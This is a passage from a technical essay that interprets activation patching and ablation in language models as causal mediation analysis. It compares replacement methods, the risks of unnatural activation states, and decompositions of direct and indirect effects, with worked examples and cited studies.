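| Consistency | Doubtful if there are several ways to set the mediator, or if people affect one another | Holds, apart from rounding errors |
| No confounding of the treatment | Randomisation ensures it; other studies must measure the common causes | Holds, because every prompt pair supplies both runs |
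| No confounding of the mediator | Randomising the treatment does not ensure it; a four-arm trial can test it | Unnecessary with patching; usually false for recorded activations |
| Positivity | Needed; fails if some mediator values never occur under one treatment | Fails for a fixed prompt, but patching creates the missing combination |
| Cross-world independence | Needed for the mediation formula; no trial of treatment and mediator can test it | Trivial for one prompt and usually false across prompts; unnecessary with patching |
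| Separable treatment components (an alternative to cross-world independence) | Depends on the treatment; a trial of the separate components can test it | Holds by construction, because the code can send different prompts to the mediator and the bypass |

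## Zero, mean and resample ablation as controlled, randomised and natural effects

Many studies have no second prompt and use ablation instead. Researchers disable a component, measure how much the model's performance drops, and use the drop as a score of the component's importance. Later layers still take input from the component, so the researchers must replace its output with zeros, an average, or its value on another prompt. This choice determines which causal effect the score estimates.

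### Two mediator values on one prompt

Let m be the replacement value. The ablation score on x is

A(x, m) = Y(x) − Y(x, m)

Zero and mean ablation set the mediator to a constant, as a controlled direct effect does, but they do not measure that effect. An ablation score compares two mediator values on one input, whereas CDE(m) compares two inputs at one mediator value. To link them, we have to ablate the component on both prompts:

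- TE − CDE(m) = [Y(x) − Y(x*)] − [Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)]
- = [Y(x) − Y(x, m)] − [Y(x*) − Y(x*, m)]
- = A(x, m) − A(x*, m)

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, calls TE − CDE(m) the "portion eliminated", the part of a treatment's effect that fixing the mediator at m would remove.

In the worked example, Y = B + M + B·M, with B = 0 and M = 1 on x*, and B = 1 and M = 3 on x. Three replacements give these scores:

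| Replacement | m | Score on x | Score on x* | TE − CDE(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 |
| Matched value, M(x*) | 1 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 |

Ablating the same component on the same prompt therefore lowers Y by 6, 2 or 4, depending on the type of ablation. The zero-ablation score of 6 equals the total effect only because Y(x, 0) and Y(x*) both happen to be 1, so the match is not evidence that the whole effect passes through the component.

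With the matched value, the score on x* is zero because the replacement is what the component already outputs there. The score on x is then TE − PDE, the total indirect effect, so a single patched run is enough to measure it. With any other constant, the score on x alone generally does not equal even the portion eliminated.

The IOI task is a partial exception. Its corrupted prompts contain neither Mary nor John, so nothing in them favours either name as the output, whether or not a head is ablated. Averaged over many randomly chosen names, the scores on x* should be about zero, and the mean-ablation score on the clean prompts should be close to TE − CDE(m).

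Zero ablation can also make a component look important when it mediates none of the effect. In the earlier case where M is 1 on both prompts, zeroing it lowers the output by 2 on x and by 1 on x*, and the difference of 1 is interaction, not mediation. Miles rejects the portion eliminated as a measure of the indirect effect for this reason, as do Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2006).

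### Values from other prompts

Didelez and colleagues propose a more general direct effect, in which the mediator is drawn from the same distribution under both treatments. They call it "standardised", after the way demographers compare death rates in two places as if both had the same age distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on one value, the result is a controlled direct effect. If it is the mediator's distribution under x*, they regard the result as a natural direct effect, provided certain conditions hold.

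Later authors keep these last two apart. A natural effect gives each unit its own value M(x*), whereas a randomised interventional effect gives it a value drawn from the whole group. Let G(x*) be such a draw from the values of M(x*) across all prompts, and G(x) a draw from the values of M(x). The randomised interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x*))]

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on a randomly chosen prompt. If that prompt comes from the corrupted set, the average score is E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, G(x*))], which has two parts:

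- E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, G(x))], the cost of shuffling the clean values among the clean prompts
- E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x*))], the randomised interventional indirect effect

The drop in output caused by shuffling can account for the entire ablation score. Suppose Y = M·B and there are two clean prompts, one with M and B both +1 and the other with both −1, so the output is 1 on each. Suppose also that corrupting a prompt does not change its M. Patching M from the matched corrupted prompt then keeps the average output at 1, so the indirect effect is 0. If we instead draw M at random from the two prompts, it agrees with B half the time and the average output is 0. The ablation score is therefore 1, because the random draw does not preserve the match between each prompt and its own mediator value. The randomised interventional effect is 0, because the average output is 0 whether M is drawn at random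 from the clean prompts or the corrupted ones.

Miles argues that a measure of indirect effects should be zero if no unit has an indirect effect, and shows that the randomised effect can be nonzero in this case. To adapt the argument to a network, suppose a head outputs 1 on every clean prompt. In half the pairs, corruption changes this to 0, but the later layers ignore the head and the network always outputs 0. In the other half, the head still outputs 1 after corruption, and the network outputs whatever the head supplies. Patching in the head's output from the matching corrupted prompt doesn't change the network's output in any pair. If the patched value is instead drawn at random from the corrupted prompts, it is 0 half the time, so the average network output over all pairs falls from ½ to ¼. Both the resample score and the randomised effect are then ¼, even though no pair has an indirect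 effect.

Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who consider such a complete separation extremely unusual. It probably is for attention heads too, since most prompt changes alter a head's output at least slightly. But a head's output may well vary most on the prompts where it matters least, and using a random draw would then give the wrong size for the head's effect. Miles also shows that the randomised effect can have the wrong sign even without complete separation.

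Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, give two conditions under which the randomised and natural indirect effects coincide: cross-world independence, and no interaction on average between the treatment and mediator. They consider the natural effect the more fundamental measure. Epidemiologists use the randomised effect largely because they can estimate it without cross-world independence. Interpretability researchers can compute the natural effect directly, so they need some other reason to draw values at random.

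Statisticians usually draw the mediator value from people with similar background characteristics, such as age. Similarly, one could draw a prompt's mediator value only from prompts with the same template. The narrower the group, the closer the draw comes to the matched value. In the example with Y = M·B, drawing only from prompts with the same B brings the average output back to 1.

A random draw also gives a natural effect, but for a different change in the prompt. For any two prompts x′ and x, Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) is the total indirect effect of changing x′ to x. Resample ablation averages this effect over random choices of x′, which may differ from x in topic, grammar and length all at once, whereas the prompts in a matched pair differ in only one thing.

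The name "resample ablation" covers both cases. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses it for values from an independently drawn prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses it for noising, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as taking the value from the paired corrupted prompt. So readers have to check how a study chose its replacement prompts.

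### What an average keeps

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They therefore used mean ablation, which removes information that varies across a set of prompts but keeps what is constant. For example, the replacement may still indicate that a head is outputting a name, but not which name.

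Mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the pABC prompts, which have three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a noun in one template and a verb in another. Their replacement is a constant for each template.

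Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher first hypothesises what information each component carries. The test then replaces the component's activation with its value on a random prompt that agrees on that information. Components hypothesised not to matter get values from arbitrary prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. In mediation terms, this is a random draw within groups defined by the hypothesis.

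*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most of their weights at zero, repeats three objections to mean ablation from Chan and colleagues: the average may be a value that the model never produces, its effects on performance can be unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may need. In the study's early tests, replacing activations with random draws disrupted circuits much more than replacing them with averages. The study still uses averages, accepting the loss of rigour. It reports that mean ablation yields much more complete circuits than activation patching does. This makes sense if patching from a matched prompt leaves intact everything that the two prompts share, because the components that handle it would then go undetected.

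### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the component would have passed on. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. They argue that a measure of importance should count only deletion, so they look for the replacement that does the least additional harm.

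Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task. No replacement independent of the prompt can do better, even a random one, because a random draw uses different constants on different runs, and their average result can't be better than that of the best constant.

We can check this on the worked example by averaging the squared error over both prompts. The error is 18.5 with zero ablation and 2.5 with mean ablation. Drawing 1 or 3 at random gives an error of 5, although the average output on x is the same as with the mean. The best constant is 2.6, which gives an error of 1.6 and changes the output on x by only 0.8.

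Li and Janson compared the replacements on the IOI task, for each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They measured how far the ablated model's predictions diverged from the original ones.

| Replacement | Loss with the optimal constant, as a share of the loss with this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
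| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation is avoidable. Li and Janson attribute all the avoidable loss to spoofing. But they fit the constant to one task, so it can carry information that holds across the task, even if the component does not normally supply that information. In the worked example, the constant 2.6 is not the mediator's value on either prompt. A low score shows that the model can perform well without the component's prompt-specific information when a tuned constant replaces it, but not that the component contributes little in an ordinary run.

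*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its ways of finding circuits. It starts from each component's average and adjusts that value by gradient descent until the loss stops improving.

The replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | Causal reading | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Constant mediator; gives CDE(0) if applied to both prompts | What would the model lose if this component wrote nothing? |
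| Mean | Constant mediator; gives CDE(m) if applied to both prompts | What would it lose if the component supplied only what is typical of the averaged prompts? |
| Optimal constant | Constant mediator, with m fitted to the task | How well could the model do without this component's prompt-specific information? |
| Value from a random prompt | Randomised intervention | How much does the output depend on the component's value belonging to this prompt? |
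| Value from the matched prompt | Natural effect (TIE on the clean prompt) | How much of the change in output would disappear if this component did not respond to the change of prompt? |

Zero is the right choice for an engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation, because a deleted head contributes exactly zero. Using the matched value measures a narrower effect that depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses components that detect that the prompt is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because their role is the same in both prompts.

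### Gaussian noise in place of a second prompt

Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, such as the subject of the sentence, and then patch in clean activations. This is denoising, so it measures a pure indirect effect with the noisy input as x*. The noise affects the reference state of the whole network, including the paths that bypass the mediator.

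In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and patched several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words, where there was hardly a peak at all. Noise does not always exaggerate peaks, since swapping words produced the sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

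On the IOI task, they corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by swapping it for "Mary", which reverses the right answer. With probability as the outcome, the swap detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, whereas noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head, appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

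The name movers' attention suggests why. On clean prompts, they give the correct name an average weight of 0.58. After the swap, they attend just as strongly to the other name, which is now correct. After noise, they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovers 104 per cent of the lost logit difference after the swap, but only 49 per cent after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the name movers as well as removing the information they need. They call their evidence tentative, but it shows that the S-inhibition heads' indirect effect depends heavily on the choice of x*.

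The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original studies used, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves little effect to measure.

Li and Janson replaced the noise with a constant embedding trained to make recovery as complete as possible. In GPT-2 XL, patching attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 per cent with noise. The training would be expected to produce some of this increase, but it does not so easily explain why the average effect of less important layers fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent.

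### How much circuit scores depend on the replacement

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes and got scores from below zero to above 100 per cent. They varied the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, and whether to ablate at every token.

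Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they ablated with values from single pABC prompts than with averages over pABC prompts. The difference was statistically significant for whole components but not for connections. The score under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. This may be because an average over few prompts still contains traces of particular names, and so acts partly like a random draw.

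A toy model shows that this is more than measurement noise. Tracr compiles short algorithms into transformers, so the correct circuit should be known in advance. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit by that definition. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resample ablation, and their three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resample ablation too, all three methods found it perfectly.

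They draw the same distinction for the IOI task. Researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation. Those who take that decision as given and ask how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. The effect measured by zero ablation also includes any harm done by an unfamiliar value, so it does not isolate the decision to output a name.

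Later studies found that the choice of replacement can change a qualitative conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs used to extract them. Under resample ablation they had a small advantage, which was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21), and under zero ablation it disappeared, reversing in two models. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the baseline, the circuits' shared core, had almost no accuracy left in the larger models.

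A high score under zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt models to languages with little training data, compared the heads in its circuit with a control set labelled "near-zero". In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only the control heads preserved the most accuracy on several languages, but removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the network has redundant heads.

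Some results do not depend on the replacement. The 2025 paper *Function Induction and Task Generalization* examines models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3. It ablated the heads responsible using zeros, averages from ordinary addition, and values matched to each question. In all three cases, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0 per cent and the models gave the ordinary answer every time. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so smaller differences between the methods could have gone unnoticed.

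Checking results with several replacement methods is becoming standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and compares removal with patching in both directions, without assuming there is one correct circuit.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the choice of replacement value mattered less than whether other heads were ablated at the same time. The study tried to find the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and measured success by the probability that a backup head ranks above a head of another kind, which is 0.5 for random guessing. When heads were ablated one at a time, this probability was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with random values, 0.70 with Gaussian values and 0.75 with averages. When heads were ranked by their effect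 while other heads were also ablated, it was at least 0.94 with every replacement.

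## Mixed activation states and the choice of mediator

Even with a matched prompt, a patched run combines the mediator's value from one prompt with the bypass's values from the other. The output is the counterfactual outcome in the definition, but the network may never combine those values in ordinary use. This doesn't matter for the total effect, which compares two unpatched runs, but each of the other effects depends on at least one patched run. Those effects also depend on which part of the network the researcher calls the mediator.

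### When a combination never occurs

The corresponding worry in human studies is whether positivity holds, which researchers can at least check in their data. In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) checked it in a survey of 6,224 students, with violence in childhood as the exposure, religious involvement as the mediator and violence towards a partner as the outcome. Among 57 exposed students whose parents had certain levels of education, only 2 per cent were highly religious, just below the minimum for a reliable estimate. Chatton and colleagues think this gap arose by chance, in which case a statistical model may be able to extrapolate across it, but no statistical procedure can help if a combination of values is impossible.

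An unpatched network never satisfies positivity for a fixed prompt. A different prompt might produce something close to the mixed state, but nobody can search all prompts. Patching still yields an output, because the later layers compute on whatever activations they receive. That output is in effect an extrapolation by the network, and if the combination of activations did not arise in training, the network's response to it was never tested there.

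Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for most shapes the set of natural activations could have, some swaps of values between its members produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Replacing the second number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Swaps always stay inside the natural set only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

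The same argument works with the mediator as one coordinate and the bypass as the other. Mixed runs are then guaranteed to be natural only if every mediator value occurs with every bypass value, which is a form of positivity.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models, using three common methods that alter activations. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. None of the three methods simply copies a component's whole activation from another prompt, as standard patching does, so we can't infer from these results how far standard patching moves activations from natural ones.

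### Harmless and harmful departures

An unnatural activation does no harm if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later computation. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of variation in the neurons have no effect on the stream.

Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their toy network, four activations feed three units, and a positive total from the units means "class A". Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit. No natural input activates the third, which computes

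max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

One class B input has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the network classifies the input as "A". The researcher expected this answer, but the network never reaches it this way without this intervention.

One proposed safeguard is to move the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. In this example, the move cancels the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect was spurious. But the new point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), lies halfway between the two natural class A activations, and the network does not classify it as A either. The safeguard could therefore also remove a genuine effect.

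A patch may also seem harmless in the contexts tested but change the answer in others. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and checking whether its effect depends on context. They stress that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim being made. Such a state can show that a component is able to control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the component that way.

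### A direction that activates a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only part of a component's activation. An activation is a list of numbers, and a direction defines a weighted sum of them. Patching along a direction changes this sum to its value on another prompt and leaves the activation unchanged in all orthogonal directions. The resulting activation combines parts from two prompts, whereas patching a whole component gives it an activation that occurs naturally.

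Their toy network copies its input t. Its three hidden units have values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (t, 0, t), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with t but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the reference input is 1 and the changed input is 5. The sum h₁ + h₂ is then 1 on the reference input and 5 on the changed one. To patch along this direction, we add 2 to both units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The effects of different mediators are:

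| Mediator | Pure indirect effect | Pure direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 4 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 0 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 0 | 4 |
| h₃ | 4 | 0 |
| All three units | 4 | 0 |

The direction h₁ + h₂ appears to carry the entire effect, even though fully patching both h₁ and h₂ does not change the output. This happens because the direction varies with h₁ and affects the output through h₂.

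Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Their prompts differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first in the opening clause, so "Mary" was the right answer to both. They looked for the signal that determines which position the name movers avoid. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the expected effect on the output. They searched separately in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They patched only at the last token.

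| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion, because most of the effect disappears when they remove a part of the direction that has no influence of its own. They think it unlikely that the MLP instead contains two real signals that normally cancel out, partly because they could find directions like this one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

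*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test would also reject a good explanation. In the toy network, h₃ does carry the input, but removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves only 20 per cent of its effect.

That figure assumes we don't rescale the shortened direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than h₃ does. If we rescale both to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, each keeps its full effect. The toy network has only one output, so removing the inactive parts leaves the same direction in both cases. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction here, with or without rescaling. It is more informative for a real MLP, which outputs 768 numbers.

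Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach about 85 per cent. This objection is weaker in mediation analysis, because a component can have a sizeable indirect effect without changing the answer. Their case against a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any others, whereas the IOI directions were tested on new names and sentence templates.

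The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and changed 4 per cent of answers through the MLP and 70 per cent through the residual stream. They see the MLP direction as a fact about the geometry of activations, and reject the word "illusion". The direction does have an indirect effect as mediation analysis defines it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the MLP passes on the names' positions in an ordinary run.

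### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Some researchers now report how far their patches move activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between altered and original activations, where 1 means that they point the same way. This is only weakly reassuring, because about 95 per cent of pairs of natural activations in the study had a similarity of at least 0.997. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, uses a better measure, which compares the displacement with the natural spread between prompts. The largest displacement was 0.60 of that spread.

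The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patch if the activation is more than 2 units from the average, after adjusting for the natural variation in each direction. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is large. But if the values in a 64-dimensional component followed a normal distribution, a typical natural activation would be about 8 units from the average, so the threshold would flag almost everything.

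Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify harmful patches. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but a patch could activate them by pushing later layers outside their usual range. By switching the pathways off, they could see which successful patches had depended on them.

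Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a patch that depended on a planted pathway above one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

They instead rerun the patched pass while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer. If this removes much of the model's preference for that answer, the patch probably relied on unusual activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases but not all. This is a serious gap for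 natural effects, because a mixed run may also be unusual only in how it combines values.

Training a direction makes the problem worse. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kind, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did so on a subject-verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

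Both groups propose adding a penalty during training to keep altered states closer to natural ones. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual DAS objective with one that rewards only closeness to natural activations. This reduced a measure of distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers, which cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

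These remedies suit learned directions, which researchers can retrain, but not the natural effect of a whole head. The definition of that effect fixes the replacement at M(x*) or M(x), so adjusting the replacement would measure a different effect. Researchers can choose a more similar pair of prompts, but this also changes the effect being measured.

### What "direct" means for each mediator

A direct effect is whatever remains after we hold the mediator constant, so its meaning changes with the mediator:

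| Mediator | What the patch replaces | What counts as direct |
|---|---|---|
| One head's attention weights | How strongly the head attends to each token | All other routes, including changes in the content the head copies |
| One head's output | Everything the head adds to the stream | Routes through other heads, the MLPs and the embedding |
| One neuron at one token | A single number | Routes through all other neurons, and through the same neuron at other tokens |
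| A learned direction | One weighted sum of an activation's numbers | All other routes, including the rest of the same activation |
| A sparse autoencoder latent | The strength of one learned feature | All other routes, including other latents and whatever the autoencoder misses |
| The residual stream at one token | Everything the stream holds there at that depth | Information that later layers collect from other tokens |
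| The residual stream at all tokens | The network's entire state at that depth | Nothing |

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, whose weights are called latents. If a researcher replaces the whole activation with this approximation, the output can change even when every latent keeps its original value, so that Y(x, M(x)) no longer equals Y(x). To avoid this, the researcher can keep the original activation and add only the change in the chosen latent, multiplied by its direction.

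In the last row of the table, the output depends only on the mediator, so we can write it as g(m). The pure direct effect is then g(M(x*)) − g(M(x*)) = 0, and the pure indirect effect equals the total effect. Mueller and colleagues describe a full layer as a causal bottleneck because patching it has the same result as changing the input. The direct effect is also zero for the concept layer in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* when all the concepts together are the mediator. When the mediator is a single concept, the input can still affect the output through the others.

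Widening the mediator leaves fewer routes that bypass it. If three heads alone produce a total effect of 6, contributing 1, 2 and 3, the direct effect is 5 with the first head as the mediator, 3 with the first two, and 0 with all three. But the direct effect doesn't always shrink. In the toy network, widening the mediator from the direction h₁ + h₂ to both units raises it from 0 to 4.

The IOI experiment shows how effects along opposing routes can cancel. "Mary" is the right answer whichever name comes first, so the total effect of swapping the names should be close to zero. Yet patching the residual stream at the last token lowers the logit difference by 124 per cent, enough to make the model favour "John" on average. This happens because the patched signal encodes the old order of the names, while the name movers still read the names in their new order from earlier tokens. The fall is the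 total indirect effect, so the pure direct effect must be about as large, with the opposite sign. Patching the stream at every token would give only the sum of the two, which should be near zero.

A narrow mediator can make a signal seem absent. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction within any single head of layer 8, patching it changed no answers. Patching a direction across all the heads' combined output changed about 48 per cent of answers. The individual heads may still have an indirect effect, because counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in the logits.

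### Choosing a mediator

Mueller and colleagues suggest four criteria for a good mediator. It should use as little of the network as possible (sparsity), explain behaviour on a wide range of inputs (generality), capture little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity), and reflect what the original model does (faithfulness). To explain the behaviour, a researcher also needs a mediator that people can understand.

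No type of mediator is best on every criterion. Whole layers are few enough to search quickly and may be enough to find where to edit a model, but they reveal little about how it works. Neurons and heads are part of the original network and easy to list, though most have several unrelated roles. Learned directions often correspond better to single concepts, but there are infinitely many of them, and Mueller and colleagues warn that training can find a concept the model does not use. For this reason, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

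The size of the indirect effect is not one of the criteria for choosing a mediator. The residual stream at all tokens always carries the whole total effect, but we learn nothing from this about how the network produces that effect.

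## Interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Some paths through the network bypass any single head or neuron, and a change in the component may alter the effect that a change in those paths has on the output, or vice versa. The mediated interaction (INT) measures this dependence. There is no interaction when the mediator is the whole residual stream, because nothing bypasses it. INT is also the difference between a component's noising and denoising scores, so when it is large, a study's conclusions depend on which of the two methods its researchers used.

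### Three-way and four-way decompositions

We can get from the reference run to the changed run by changing the input first and the mediator second, which gives TE = PDE + TIE. The total indirect effect is the pure one plus the interaction, so the three-way decomposition is:

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

In the worked example, where Y = B + M + B·M, this is 6 = 2 + 2 + 2.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition also splits the pure direct effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it for an arbitrary fixed mediator value m. One part is the controlled direct effect at m, and the rest is the reference interaction:

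- INTref(m) = PDE − CDE(m) = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x, m) + Y(x*, m)
- TE = CDE(m) + INTref(m) + INT + PIE

The reference interaction is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from m to its x* value. It involves no mediation, because the mediator does not respond to the input here. In the worked example, CDE(m) = 1 + m and PDE = 2, so INTref(m) = 1 − m:

| m | CDE(m) | INTref(m) | INT | PIE | Sum |
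|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, as on x* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, as on x | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The choice of m shifts amounts between the first two parts and does not change the other two. If m is the value the mediator takes under x*, the reference interaction is zero and the decomposition reduces to the three-way one.

The invented smoking trial shows the difference between the two interactions. Smoking raised the risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points at normal blood pressure and by 3 points at high pressure, so high pressure adds 1 point to smoking's effect. Twenty per cent of people would have high pressure even if they gave up smoking, so reference interaction contributes 0.2 points to the average effect. Smoking raises the share with high pressure by another 20 percentage points, so mediated interaction also contributes 0.2 points. With a controlled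 direct effect of 2 points at normal pressure and a pure indirect effect of 0.4, the total is 2.8 points, as before. Like the mediation formula, this calculation relies on cross-world independence.

The last three parts of the four-way decomposition add up to TE − CDE(m), the "portion eliminated" introduced in the discussion of ablation. In the earlier example, where the mediator was 1 on both prompts, the portion eliminated was 1, and all of it was reference interaction. This is why zero ablation could suggest mediation in that example.

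Computing the four-way decomposition for a network takes two more forward passes, one on each prompt, with the mediator set to a reference level m. When the mediator is blood pressure, the normal level is a sensible reference, but an attention head has no equivalent, so the three-way decomposition is usually enough for patching.

### Interaction as curvature

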